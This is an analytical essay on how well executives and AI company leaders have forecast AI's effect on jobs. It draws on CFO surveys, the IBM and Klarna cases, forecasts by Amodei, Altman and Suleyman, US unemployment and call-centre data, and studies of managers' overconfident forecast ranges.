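Executives have a better record of forecasting the ordinary finances of their business. Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta survey American chief financial officers (CFOs) every quarter. The internet appendix to *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) compares the CFOs' year-ahead forecasts of sales revenue, selling prices, wages and unit costs with what the same companies later reported. When averaged by industry and year, across 14 industries from 2022 to 2025, the forecasts closely matched the outcomes on all four measures.

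Baslandze and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Gennaioli and co-authors, in which CFOs' forecasts of earnings and investment tracked the results over the next 12 months in both good and bad times. This is evidence that executives have some skill at forecasting, despite the results of the AI surveys.

The evidence has two weaknesses as support for forecasts about AI. First, industry averages hide the errors of individual companies. If two companies each forecast sales growth of 5 percent, and one grows by 15 percent while the other shrinks by 5 percent, the average forecast is exactly right even though both companies were 10 points off. Second, the CFOs missed the strong recovery in sales in 2021, after the pandemic downturn. Forecasting the effect of a fast-changing technology is probably more like forecasting that recovery than next year's wages.

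*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) checked forecasts of employment, which was not among the four variables. It used long-running panels of American and British executives who forecast their company's growth a year ahead. The paper describes the forecasts as accurate, but in one of the panels, with about 40,700 employment forecasts, the slope of the line relating actual growth to expected growth was 0.47. Perfect forecasts would give a slope of 1.

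A slope of 0.47 means that if one company forecast 10 percent growth in employment and another forecast none, the first grew by only 4.7 percentage points more on average. Accurate forecasts would give a slope of 1. Surprises that hit optimistic and pessimistic companies equally would scatter the results without lowering the slope, so ordinary bad luck doesn't explain the difference. Companies that expected to grow faster usually did, so the forecasts contained some information, but moving each one about halfway towards the average company's forecast would have made them more accurate. The slope for sales was almost the same, at 0.49.

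Both checks concern a company's total sales, costs or employment, whatever causes them to change, so neither shows that executives can predict how many jobs AI will add or remove.

### Forecasts for 2026 and for the next three years

The CFOs have also forecast AI's effect on jobs through the end of 2026. For the main paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 CFOs and other finance executives between November 2025 and January 2026. About 45 percent of the regular panel's recently active members responded. The median company had 118 employees.

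After weighting the answers to represent the American economy, the researchers estimated that AI would reduce employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026. Companies with at least 500 employees expected to lose 0.7 percent of their jobs because of AI, while smaller companies expected a slight gain.

Fortune (2026) reports that 44 percent of the CFOs plan some AI-related job cuts. This is compatible with an overall fall of 0.4 percent if the cuts are small. If all companies were the same size and the other 56 percent made no change, the companies making cuts would lose an average of 0.9 percent of their jobs. McKinsey would have counted a cut of that size as little or no change.

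The CFOs expect larger changes in the kinds of work people do. On average, they forecast that the share of their workforce in routine clerical jobs, such as data entry, will fall by about 2.2 percentage points by 2028, while the share in skilled technical jobs will rise by about 1.4 points. This forecast is more useful to someone choosing what to study than the forecast of total employment, but nobody has yet tested how well the CFOs predict these shifts.

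In their main survey, Yotzov and colleagues asked almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected employment at their companies over the past three years and how it would over the next three. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026. More than 90 percent of the executives reported no effect so far. On average, they expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. American executives expected a larger reduction of 1.2 percent, compared with the 0.09 percent reduction they estimated for the past three years.

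The average of 0.7 percent depends on how the researchers converted the answers into numbers. Executives chose from five ranges, and Yotzov and colleagues treated every effect below 5 percent as 2.5 percent and every effect above 5 percent as 7.5 percent. In the full sample, 63 percent expected no effect, 18 percent a small reduction and 8 percent a large one. The expected reductions therefore contribute

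0.18 × 2.5 + 0.08 × 7.5 = 1.05 percent

and the increases that other executives expected bring the total down to about 0.7. If the large reductions turned out to average 15 percent instead of 7.5, the overall loss would be about 1.3 percent, although no executive would have chosen a different answer. The forecast depends heavily on what happens at a small number of companies.

In early 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8 percent over three years. By the winter, their answer to the same question had risen to 1.4 percent. In a smaller follow-up, those who expected a reduction thought about two-thirds of it would come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more departures. Executives' expectations changed quickly between the two answers, but neither three-year period has ended, so the change doesn't show that the first forecast was wrong.

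In December 2025, Yotzov and colleagues asked about 3,000 American workers the same questions they had put to executives. On average, the workers expected AI to increase employment at their company by 0.5 percent over three years, while American executives expected it to reduce employment by 1.2 percent. Executives know more about hiring plans, but the surveys by McKinsey and the New York Fed suggest that they tend to expect cuts sooner than they happen. Neither group's forecast can be checked before the end of 2028.

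The executives' forecast of AI adoption already looks too low. Across the four countries, 69 percent of companies used AI, and 75 percent expected to use it over the next three years. Yet in Britain, the share using AI rose from 61 to 71 percent in less than a year. Service firms around New York also underestimated adoption.

The employment forecasts will be difficult to score even after their dates have passed, because executives' accounts of the past may not be reliable either. Baslandze and colleagues asked the CFOs how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives a second estimate of the productivity gain. The direct answers averaged 1.8 percent, but the revenue and employment answers implied only 0.6 percent. Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue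 will probably arrive later. The CFOs may also have been counting improvements in quality, and some may have overestimated AI's effect.

### The claim that most office work will be automated within 18 months

In a February 2026 survey, 60 percent of 933 American business leaders agreed with a much more dramatic forecast, that most white-collar work would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months (discussed in Tsipursky, 2026, *Why Executives May Be Overestimating The Speed Of AI's White-Collar Takeover*). The 18 months end in August 2027, so the forecast is still open.

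The 18-month deadline came from a prediction that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had made earlier in the month. Sixty percent of the business leaders surveyed agreed with it, though about half of those agreed only somewhat. Respondents might have answered very differently if asked to choose a date without a suggestion.

As people repeated the claim, a forecast mainly about capability also became one that readers would take to be about employment. Tsipursky says Suleyman predicted that AI would perform most professional tasks as well as a person and fully automate many tasks done on a computer. The survey asked about the automation of most white-collar work, and the summary above Tsipursky's article says that most white-collar jobs will be automated. Julia Toothacre, chief career strategist at the company that ran the survey, told Tsipursky that the 60 percent figure was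 partly aspirational, because senior leaders hear sweeping predictions and turn them into business targets.

American executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey made far more modest forecasts for their own companies. They expected AI to cut employment by 1.2 percent over three years, twice as long as the 18 months. The surveys questioned different people, so individual executives did not necessarily contradict themselves, and an executive can expect rapid automation without expecting job losses. But if white-collar staff do half of a company's work and AI takes over most of their work, more than a quarter of the company's work would no longer need people. If employment fell by only 1.2 percent, the company would have to find other work for nearly everyone affected.

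Other surveys also give reason to doubt this one's sample. In this survey, 42 percent of business leaders said that AI was already shrinking their workforce, but only 14 percent of McKinsey's respondents reported an AI-related decrease of 3 percent or more, and about nine in ten American executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported no effect on employment. Differences in wording could explain some of this gap, since the 42 percent included companies that were combining roles or not replacing people who left.

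How the surveys recruited people may also matter. The survey of 933 business leaders ran online and used screening questions to identify executives. Yotzov and colleagues warn that when online surveys pay people in a narrow group such as senior executives, up to 80 percent of respondents can be impostors. For their American and British panels, staff telephoned companies to confirm each person's position, and the executives received no payment.

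## What chief executives have said about AI and jobs since 2023

Survey respondents are anonymous, but some chief executives have made their forecasts in public. Arvind Krishna of IBM and Sebastian Siemiatkowski of Klarna, a Swedish payments company, predicted cuts to their own staff early enough that their predictions can be compared with several years of results. The heads of AI companies have made much broader forecasts, and some of them backed away from those forecasts in 2026.

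### IBM's back office

In an interview with Bloomberg on May 1, 2023, Krishna said IBM expected to pause hiring for back-office roles, such as those in human resources, that AI might replace in the coming years. About 26,000 people worked in back-office jobs. Ford (2023), in *IBM’s CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work*, quotes him saying he "could easily see" AI and automation replacing 30 percent of them over five years. That comes to 7,800 jobs, or 3 percent of a workforce that the South China Morning Post put at about 260,000. Part of any reduction would come from not replacing people who left, and IBM was still hiring software developers and staff who deal with customers. CRN's *IBM Explores AI, Automation To Replace Thousands Of Jobs* reports that IBM responded to the headlines by saying it had no "blanket" pause on hiring.

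IBM has credited AI with far fewer replacements than forecast. In May 2025 Krishna told The Wall Street Journal that AI agents had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, and that IBM had hired more programmers and salespeople. At an even pace, the forecast of 7,800 replacements in five years would have meant about 3,100 by then. The comparison is rough because the forecast covered the whole back office, while the later figure covered only human resources.

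IBM's total headcount doesn't show whether Krishna's forecast was right. The company's annual reports, which count more people than Bloomberg did, give about 288,000 employees at the end of 2022 and 270,000 at the end of 2024. That drop is more than twice the 7,800 jobs in the forecast, but IBM also sold businesses and made ordinary layoffs in those years. In November 2025 it announced that it would cut a further low single-digit percentage of its staff. Three months later it said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, including for software jobs.

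The German article *75 % weniger HR-Tickets* (2026) reports that IBM now handles three quarters fewer human-resources requests than in 2016. AI clearly does some of this work, but part of the fall may predate Krishna's forecast. The requests that still reach a person are probably harder, so the department can't shrink by three quarters.

Krishna's view seems roughly unchanged since 2023. Millward (2026), in *In The Age Of AI, ‘Who Do You Want To Trust?’*, reports that Krishna thinks AI can raise productivity by 30 to 40 percent. A back office that becomes 40 percent more productive needs 71 percent (1/1.4) of its former labour for the same work, a cut of nearly 30 percent. His forecast runs until May 2028.

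### Klarna's hiring freeze and its customer service

Siemiatkowski's plans for Klarna were much more drastic.

| Date | Employees | Forecast or decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | More than 7,000 at the peak | – |
| Late 2023 | About 4,500 | Klarna stops hiring |
| 2024 | About 3,500 | Siemiatkowski wants about 2,000, with no deadline |
| February 2026 | Fewer than 3,000 | He expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030, without layoffs |

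Fortune (2024) reported the first target in August 2024, and Munis (2026), in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, the second.

The decline since 2023 is almost exactly what a hiring freeze would produce. According to Fortune (2025), 20 percent of Klarna's employees leave in a normal year. If the company replaced nobody, its workforce of 4,500 would fall to 3,600 after one year and 2,880 after two. The headcount therefore shows that Siemiatkowski kept to his decision, but it is poor evidence of how many jobs AI could do. Klarna's revenue is better evidence. According to Klarna (2026), revenue grew by 104 percent between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025 while operating expenses fell by 8 percent, so the company grew with far fewer people.

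Klarna's workforce would have to shrink by about 10 percent a year to go from 3,000 employees to 2,000 in four years. The company could do that while still replacing half of the people who leave, so its forecast for 2030 is less bold than it sounds.

Some accounts overstate AI's role in Klarna's fall from 7,000 to 3,000 employees by crediting it with the whole reduction. Klarna laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. About 2,500 of the 4,000 jobs had gone by the time Klarna stopped hiring in late 2023, and the company launched its AI customer-service assistant only in early 2024.

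Klarna's AI assistant mainly affected customer service agents who worked for outside contractors and so were never part of Klarna's headcount. In February 2024 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. CXM (2025) reports that the figure had risen to 853 by November 2025, with savings of about $60 million. Siemiatkowski says the agents moved to other clients and nobody lost a job, according to Customer Experience Dive. Klarna is not well placed to know this, and a contractor that loses work may hire fewer people later. Customer Experience Dive also reports that Klarna's spending on customer service and operations fell about 11 percent, from $57 million in the first quarter of 2024 to $51 million a year later.

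In February 2025 Siemiatkowski said that AI could already do every job people do. Three months later he said that Klarna had cut customer service costs too far, as Bloomberg's *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025) reported. He said this had led to "lower quality" and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna began recruiting agents who work from home and, like Uber drivers, log in when they want to work.

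The agents were contractors, and Klarna did not reverse its broader policy, although people often describe the company as having fired its staff for AI and then hired them back. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, apart from these freelance agents. By February 2026 the assistant was answering simple questions, such as whether a payment had gone through, and customers could speak to a person if they wanted. The business has continued to grow, though more slowly. Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) reports that revenue rose 12 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and that the net loss narrowed.

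Klarna's workforce is so far shrinking as Siemiatkowski forecast, but his claim that AI could already do every job proved wrong in the department where the company had relied on AI most.

### Amodei's forecast about code

The heads of AI companies have mostly forecast what will happen at other companies. The table also includes Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who disagrees with much of the alarm.

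| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI will write 90 percent of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry, about right for Anthropic |
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI may write essentially all code in 12 months | March 2026 | Too early |
| May 2025 | Amodei | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent in one to five years | May 2030 | Open |
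| July 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Customer-support jobs will be "totally, totally gone" | None | Impossible to score |
| February 2026 | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks in 12 to 18 months | August 2027 | Open |
| July 2026 | McCrory | AI will not make unemployment noticeably higher within a year | July 2027 | Open |

Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York on March 10, 2025, that he expected AI to be writing 90 percent of the code in "three to six months", and that in twelve months the world might be one where "AI is writing essentially all of the code". He did not say whose code he meant, and whether the forecast was right depends on that.

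Amodei's forecast was close for Anthropic itself. In October 2025, a month after the deadline, he said AI was writing 90 percent of the code there and at several companies Anthropic worked with. Google, one of the heaviest users of AI, said that autumn that AI generated nearly half of its code. Most software companies were probably well below that, so the forecast was wrong for the industry. The second deadline passed in March 2026. Shortly before it, some Anthropic engineers said AI wrote all their code, but the company put its overall share at 70 to 90 percent.

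These percentages also overstate AI's share of the work, because they usually count lines of code and AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same job. Still, AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei was wrong mainly about how quickly other companies would reach that point. Musk's predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive were off by much longer.

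Amodei said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how its parts fit together, and that AI would make them more productive as long as it couldn't do those things. He thought AI would eventually do them too, but he did not claim that programmers would be out of work by the end of 2025.

### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

Amodei's best-known forecast came in an Axios interview published on May 28, 2025. He said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That window runs from May 2026 to May 2030.

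Other accounts describe Amodei's forecast as broader than it was. Munis applies it to half of all entry-level jobs, which would include shop assistants and kitchen staff. In *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, Mousicos (2026) writes that Amodei predicted AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs.

Even the original forecast will be hard to score, because Amodei said only that it "could" happen and American statistics have no category for entry-level white-collar jobs. A scorer might use the number of recent graduates in office occupations instead. The unemployment figure is much easier to score. In the present labour force of 170.5 million, a 10 percent rate would mean 17 million people out of work, about 10 million more than in November 2026. Unemployment would have to rise by an average of about 240,000 people a month from then until May 2030.

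Amodei's emphasis has shifted several times since. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he was more hopeful and cited the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI does 90 percent of a job, Amodei said, people can spend all their time on the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive.

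This is possible, but an employer would then have to sell ten times as much to keep everyone busy. Demand for software might grow that much as software gets cheaper, but a company needs only one audit of its accounts a year, whatever the price.

By June Amodei was again more pessimistic. He suggested that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Anthropic took a similar position that year in a policy paper that includes scenarios where economic output doubles but wages collapse.

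In November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported a similar warning from Amodei that AI might take over more and more junior office jobs in the next five years. If those five years start in November 2026, the deadline has moved from May 2030 to November 2031. A forecast can't be proved wrong if its deadline keeps moving, so it is fairer to score the 2025 version.

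### Altman and Suleyman revise their forecasts

At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, Altman said that AI would make some kinds of job disappear completely, giving customer support as the example, but he gave no date. In May 2026, in a video interview at a Commonwealth Bank of Australia event, he said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. Mousicos quotes him as saying his "intuitions were just off".

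This is an unusually clear admission, and it is informative because Altman knew better than almost anyone how capable the models were. But it covers only the period up to May 2026, and he did not say the jobs were safe.

In February 2026, Suleyman forecast in the Financial Times that within 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers and accountants. The survey of business leaders described earlier took its deadline from this forecast. On a podcast in June, he explained that he expected AI to help these people complete tasks, not to replace their roles.

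Suleyman's explanation is consistent with the wording of his forecast, which referred to tasks from the start. It is harder to reconcile with the phrase "fully automated". Software that does most of an accountant's tasks from start to finish is doing more than helping, and the accountant would keep a full-time job only if there were enough other work. The forecast about AI's capabilities still stands, but after the June podcast it would be unfair to cite Suleyman as predicting that most white-collar jobs will be gone by the forecast date.

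### McCrory's explanation for the missing job losses

In July 2026 McCrory published an essay on X summarising 18 months of Anthropic's economic research. He saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate had not become more likely to be unemployed than other workers.

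Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) summarises McCrory's explanation. AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged", meaning that a model may do one task brilliantly and fail at another that looks just as easy. Every occupation in the O*NET database includes at least one task that Claude does not regularly handle. People therefore decide what needs doing, hand over parts of it and check the results. Those who know their field well succeed more often and recover better from the model's mistakes. Users also get better results after six months of practice, which he thinks would not happen if AI were good enough on its own.

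His evidence about how people work with Claude now is convincing, but it doesn't show that jobs are safe. An occupation can lose most of its workers long before AI can do every task in it. If one person with AI can do the work of five, four of them need other jobs, even though AI can't replace the fifth. The evidence that practice helps also comes from people who chose to keep using Claude, and those who got little out of it may have stopped.

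McCrory thinks later models may replace people more than today's do. He also thinks weak hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI deserves watching, although interest rates and remote work make its cause hard to isolate. AI that improves itself could also speed up innovation, unless some essential tasks prove very hard to automate and slow overall progress.

McCrory and Amodei could both turn out to be right, because McCrory was describing the past and forecasting one year ahead, while Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. Lichtenberg's headline nonetheless presents the essay as proof that Amodei was wrong. McCrory and Amodei do disagree about how AI works in practice, since Amodei calls it a general substitute for labour and McCrory finds that it mostly makes skilled people more productive.

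### American unemployment in November 2026

The latest figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), look nothing like Amodei's 10 to 20 percent.

| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| Unemployed people | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |
| Employed people | 163.8 million | 163.6 million |
| Labour force participation | 62.5 percent | 61.8 percent |
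| Unemployment, graduates aged 25 and over | 2.9 percent | 2.4 percent |
| Unemployment, high-school graduates without college, aged 25 and over | 4.4 percent | 3.8 percent |

Unemployment fell because about a million people left the labour force, while the number of people with jobs did not grow. If participation had stayed at 62.5 percent with the same employment, the unemployment rate would have been about 5.1 percent. Ageing and lower immigration both reduce the labour force, and the agency's yearly updates to its population estimates make comparisons across January less exact. These totals give no evidence that AI caused people to leave.

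Hiring is weak as well. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs. One month is weak evidence, since the margin of error is larger than the 96,000 gap between the forecast and the result. But employers had added an average of only 67,000 jobs a month over the previous 12 months, nearly half of them in health care. Finance, where AI can do many of the tasks, has lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025.

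The rate for graduates covers everyone over 25 with a degree, so it could hide trouble among recent graduates. The study of recent graduates described earlier found no significant rise in their unemployment in summer 2026. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) argues that young people do face a crisis, but that a slowing economy explains it better than AI does. It cites a slowdown in summer hiring of teenagers, mostly in businesses that AI hardly affects.

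SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. If AI were causing the weakness in the job market, unemployment should have risen most among the workers whose jobs AI can do.

### Call centres

Early effects should be easier to see in call centres than in the national totals, because AI can often handle their conversations. Altman singled out this work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, a company that tracks workforces, estimates that worldwide call-centre employment has fallen 5.3 percent since its peak in December 2023. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight,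 and the most recent fall was the steepest.

The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Revelio also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. Both grew together before ChatGPT. Afterwards, call centres stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. A general slowdown would have affected both, so the comparison makes AI a more likely cause, though it doesn't rule out other causes.

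Most people who leave call centres do not move up. In the middle-income countries, only 10.8 percent of those who change jobs move into technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

The Philippines seems to contradict the global trend. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that Philippine contact-centre and business-process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million. *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) contrasts the country's growth with Altman's forecast.

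The two sets of figures are compatible, because the industry can grow in the Philippines while it shrinks worldwide. The Philippine total also includes back-office work as well as calls, and it stops at the end of 2025. AI may also be helping to move jobs there from richer countries. Fortune (2026) cites research in which automatic translation on eBay increased international exports by 17.5 percent, and the economist Emma Harrington thinks AI may now be making labour easier to trade across borders in the same way. The Philippine industry has nevertheless lowered its expectations, from 2.5 million workers by 2028 to at most 2.14 million.

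Jamaica's outsourcing industry shows how hard it is to identify the cause of job losses in one country. The Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026) reports that outsourcing employment there fell by a third in two years, to about 40,000. The head of the industry association blamed low productivity, a shortage of suitable workers and Hurricane Melissa, which struck in October 2025. Low productivity and AI may not be separate explanations, since a client with a cheap automated alternative is less willing to tolerate an unproductive call centre.

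The global decline is also smaller than one would expect from the technology alone. In a study published in 2025, support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. If every call centre achieved this gain and the number of problems stayed the same, employment would fall by 13 percent (1 − 1/1.15). Either many centres have not adopted such tools or customers are asking for more help. The industry expects larger savings, and the chief executive of the outsourcing company TaskUs has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent.

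### The case that the warnings are right but early

The best argument for taking the warnings seriously is how fast AI is improving. When Amodei made his coding forecast in March 2025, the evaluation group METR estimated that the best public model succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about an hour. By late 2026, AI agents often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Going from one hour to an eight-hour day in 21 months is three doublings, or one every seven months. At that pace, by May 2030 agents would be handling tasks that take a person nearly three months. An employer could then give an agent a whole project, including the planning and checking that McCrory says still depend on people.

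Steady employment until then would not disprove the forecast, because the effect on jobs may come suddenly. As long as AI can't do some essential part of a job, better AI makes the worker more productive and can lead to more hiring. Once AI can do that part too, the employer no longer needs the worker.

Employers also react slowly, as Klarna did by waiting for people to leave. Unemployment can then rise quickly in a recession. The American rate rose from 5 percent in December 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009, so a rate of 4 percent in late 2026 could still reach 10 percent by 2030.

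Some of the warnings come from people who don't sell AI. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said that earlier technologies had ultimately left enough jobs for people but that "this may be different", according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. Banks and economic institutions, however, mostly forecast higher productivity and only a small rise in unemployment.

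### The case against

The same rapid progress is also the main evidence against the warnings. Altman correctly predicted that AI would improve quickly, but he was wrong about what it would do to jobs by 2026. McCrory estimates that the quality-adjusted output of AI systems grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in both 2024 and 2025, or more than 400-fold over the two years. American output per hour of work grew by 2.0 percent a year from early 2022 to early 2026, compared with 1.6 percent before the pandemic. If a 400-fold increase in AI's output had so little effect on the economy, another large increase may also do much less than its size suggests.

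Call-centre employment has fallen by roughly 2 percent a year since its peak. To reach half its peak level by May 2030, it would have to fall by about 15 percent a year from now on, seven times as fast. Amodei's forecast predicts losses on that scale for entry-level office work in general, much of which is harder to automate than answering calls.

Customers can also slow the change, even where the technology works. Klarna's chief executive was eager to use an AI assistant that handled the work of hundreds of agents, but the company still brought people back because customers wanted them.

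Unemployment was nowhere near 10 percent in 2026, one year after Amodei's interview, which rules out the early end of his range. The 2026 labour figures are much weaker evidence about 2030, because the AI that employers were using still needed people to direct it. At the present pace, it looks unlikely that half of entry-level white-collar jobs will disappear by 2030. For the forecast to be right, call-centre employment will probably have to start falling several times faster within the next year or two.

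## Why executives' forecasts miss

People usually explain executives' bad forecasts about automation in one of four ways: the executives draw the wrong conclusions about jobs from the technology, know too little about the world outside their company, are too sure of themselves, or benefit from making the prediction. All four sound plausible, so the table lists some of the failed forecasts these explanations must account for.

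| Forecast | Did the technology work in time? | What happened to jobs? |
|---|---|---|
| Roger Smith: robots will close General Motors' gap with Japan | Not well enough | They fell, largely because the company lost customers |
| Terry Gou: Foxconn will have a million robots by 2014 | No | They fell later, with far fewer robots |
| Elon Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | No | No effect on drivers |
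| Sam Altman: AI will have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by 2026 | Yes | Fewer losses than he expected |
| McKinsey's respondents: AI will reduce employment at 32 percent of organisations within a year | Yes, for many tasks | 14 percent reported a reduction |

### From capability to jobs

Altman's forecast is the clearest example of predicting job losses directly from what AI can do. AI improved about as fast as he expected, but employers kept more of the jobs than he predicted. Geoffrey Hinton, a researcher rather than an executive, made much the same mistake about radiologists. This explanation doesn't fit Smith, Gou or Musk, whose machines, including Musk's robotaxis, weren't ready.

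Forgetting about demand also explains why the radiology forecast missed; hospitals kept ordering more scans. That explanation is less convincing for the company surveys, because many executives seem to want more output from the staff they have. When Baslandze and colleagues asked CFOs to rate their reasons for investing in AI from 0 to 4, more efficient production averaged 2.9 and lower labour costs 2.0.

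Executives sometimes expect too much new work instead of overlooking it. Companies in the S&P Global survey expected AI to add jobs on balance, but a year later more of them reported cuts than gains. The World Economic Forum made a similar mistake in its enthusiasm for prompt engineering.

More of the forecasts missed because executives underestimated how long it takes to reorganise a company. General Motors bought robots faster than it changed how people designed and built cars, and Klarna moved much of its customer service to AI, then found that customers still wanted people. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, as cited by Tsipursky, 88 percent of respondents reported regular AI use in at least one business function, but nearly two-thirds said their organisation had not begun to scale it up. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, among CFOs whose companies had not invested in AI in 2025, 42 percent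 considered the technology too immature and 36 percent said their staff were not trained to use it.

Executives can underestimate how many companies will start using AI and still overestimate how many jobs it will affect. Service firms around New York adopted AI faster than they had forecast, but only 17 percent of workers at the typical firm used it. If AI saved those workers 15 percent of their time, the firm would save about 2.6 percent of its labour (0.17 × 15).

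Jobs can take years to disappear even after the technology that replaces them is ready. A forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gives the example of people who process photographic film. Digital cameras had made most of their work obsolete, but their number took five years, from 2010 to 2015, to fall by half.

### What executives can't see from inside the company

An executive knows the company's plans but has to guess what competitors, customers and workers will do. Suppose ten companies of equal size share a market. Five buy AI and each expects to grow by 10 percent by winning customers, while the other five expect no change. Together, their forecasts imply that the industry will grow by 5 percent. If total sales stay the same and the five adopters do grow by 10 percent, the other five must shrink by 10 percent. Half of the executives forecast their own company's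 growth correctly, but the industry forecast was wrong. Roughly the same thing happened in French manufacturing, where companies that bought robots grew while their competitors shrank.

This problem is a good reason to distrust global totals built from employers' answers, such as the World Economic Forum's. It explains little of the error in the McKinsey survey, which asked respondents how AI would change their own organisations. Competitors and customers also affect those changes, but an organisation largely decides for itself whether to cut jobs because of AI.

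Plans to shrink a company through a hiring freeze also depend on how many workers leave. If half of the people who normally leave Klarna stayed because the job market was weak, its hiring freeze would shrink the company by 10 percent a year instead of 20.

Some errors arise inside the company. A CFO who expects much higher output should usually expect to need more labour, materials or equipment too, so if output differs from its forecast, inputs should differ from theirs in a similar way. Giustinelli and Rossi, in *The Coherence Side of Rationality*, tested this with the Duke University survey of executives at large American companies. For 55 percent of the CFOs, the forecasts of output and inputs were inconsistent, possibly because executives make each forecast separately. The CFOs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues may have done this too, since their direct estimates of AI's productivity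 gain were three times what their answers about revenue and employment implied.

### Ranges that are too narrow

The best evidence that executives are overconfident comes from their stock market forecasts. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), analysed 13,346 one-year forecasts that senior American finance executives, mostly CFOs, made between 2001 and 2011. Each executive predicted the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. If the executives were well calibrated, the actual return would land between the two figures 80 percent of the time. It did so 36.3 percent of the time, and only 59 percent of the time even in the calmest quarters.

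The executives' ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide. Historically, the middle 80 percent of actual one-year returns spanned 42.2 points, and only 3.4 percent of the executives gave a range wider than that. The narrowness of the ranges alone can account for the result. If returns follow a bell curve with that historical spread, a 14.5-point range centered on the average return would contain the outcome about 34 percent of the time.

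The 13,346 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests, because all the executives who answered in one quarter were predicting the same return. For example, none of the 280 CFOs surveyed in early 2008 gave a range that included the crash. Later data make it unlikely that the result was just bad luck. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) extended the survey to 2017 and found an even lower success rate, 24 percent, in the added years.

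The CFOs' average forecast was a return of 5.0 percent, which matched the average outcome, so they were not too optimistic on average. But they learned little from their mistakes. After a return fell outside their range, they widened the next range by about 2 percentage points on average, and by the ninth miss they no longer widened it.

Barrero (2019), in *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs*, found the same overconfidence in managers' forecasts for their own companies. In a confidential survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, managers described five possible outcomes for sales growth over the next year and gave each a probability. Their answers implied that they expected to be off by about 4 percentage points on average, but they were off by about 18.

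The managers in Barrero's study were not too optimistic about sales on average either, but they overestimated how long current conditions would last. For each extra percentage point of growth at the time of the forecast, they overestimated the following year's growth by another 0.2 points. A manager whose company was growing by 20 percent would therefore tend to forecast 4 points higher, relative to the actual outcome, than one whose company was not growing.

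These findings apply only partly to technology forecasts. They are a good reason to widen any range an executive gives, but nobody has measured how much wider a technology forecast's range should be. The stock-market ranges needed to be about three times as wide. Narrow ranges also can't explain errors that all go in the same direction, such as Musk repeatedly predicting self-driving cars too early or the McKinsey respondents predicting too many cuts.

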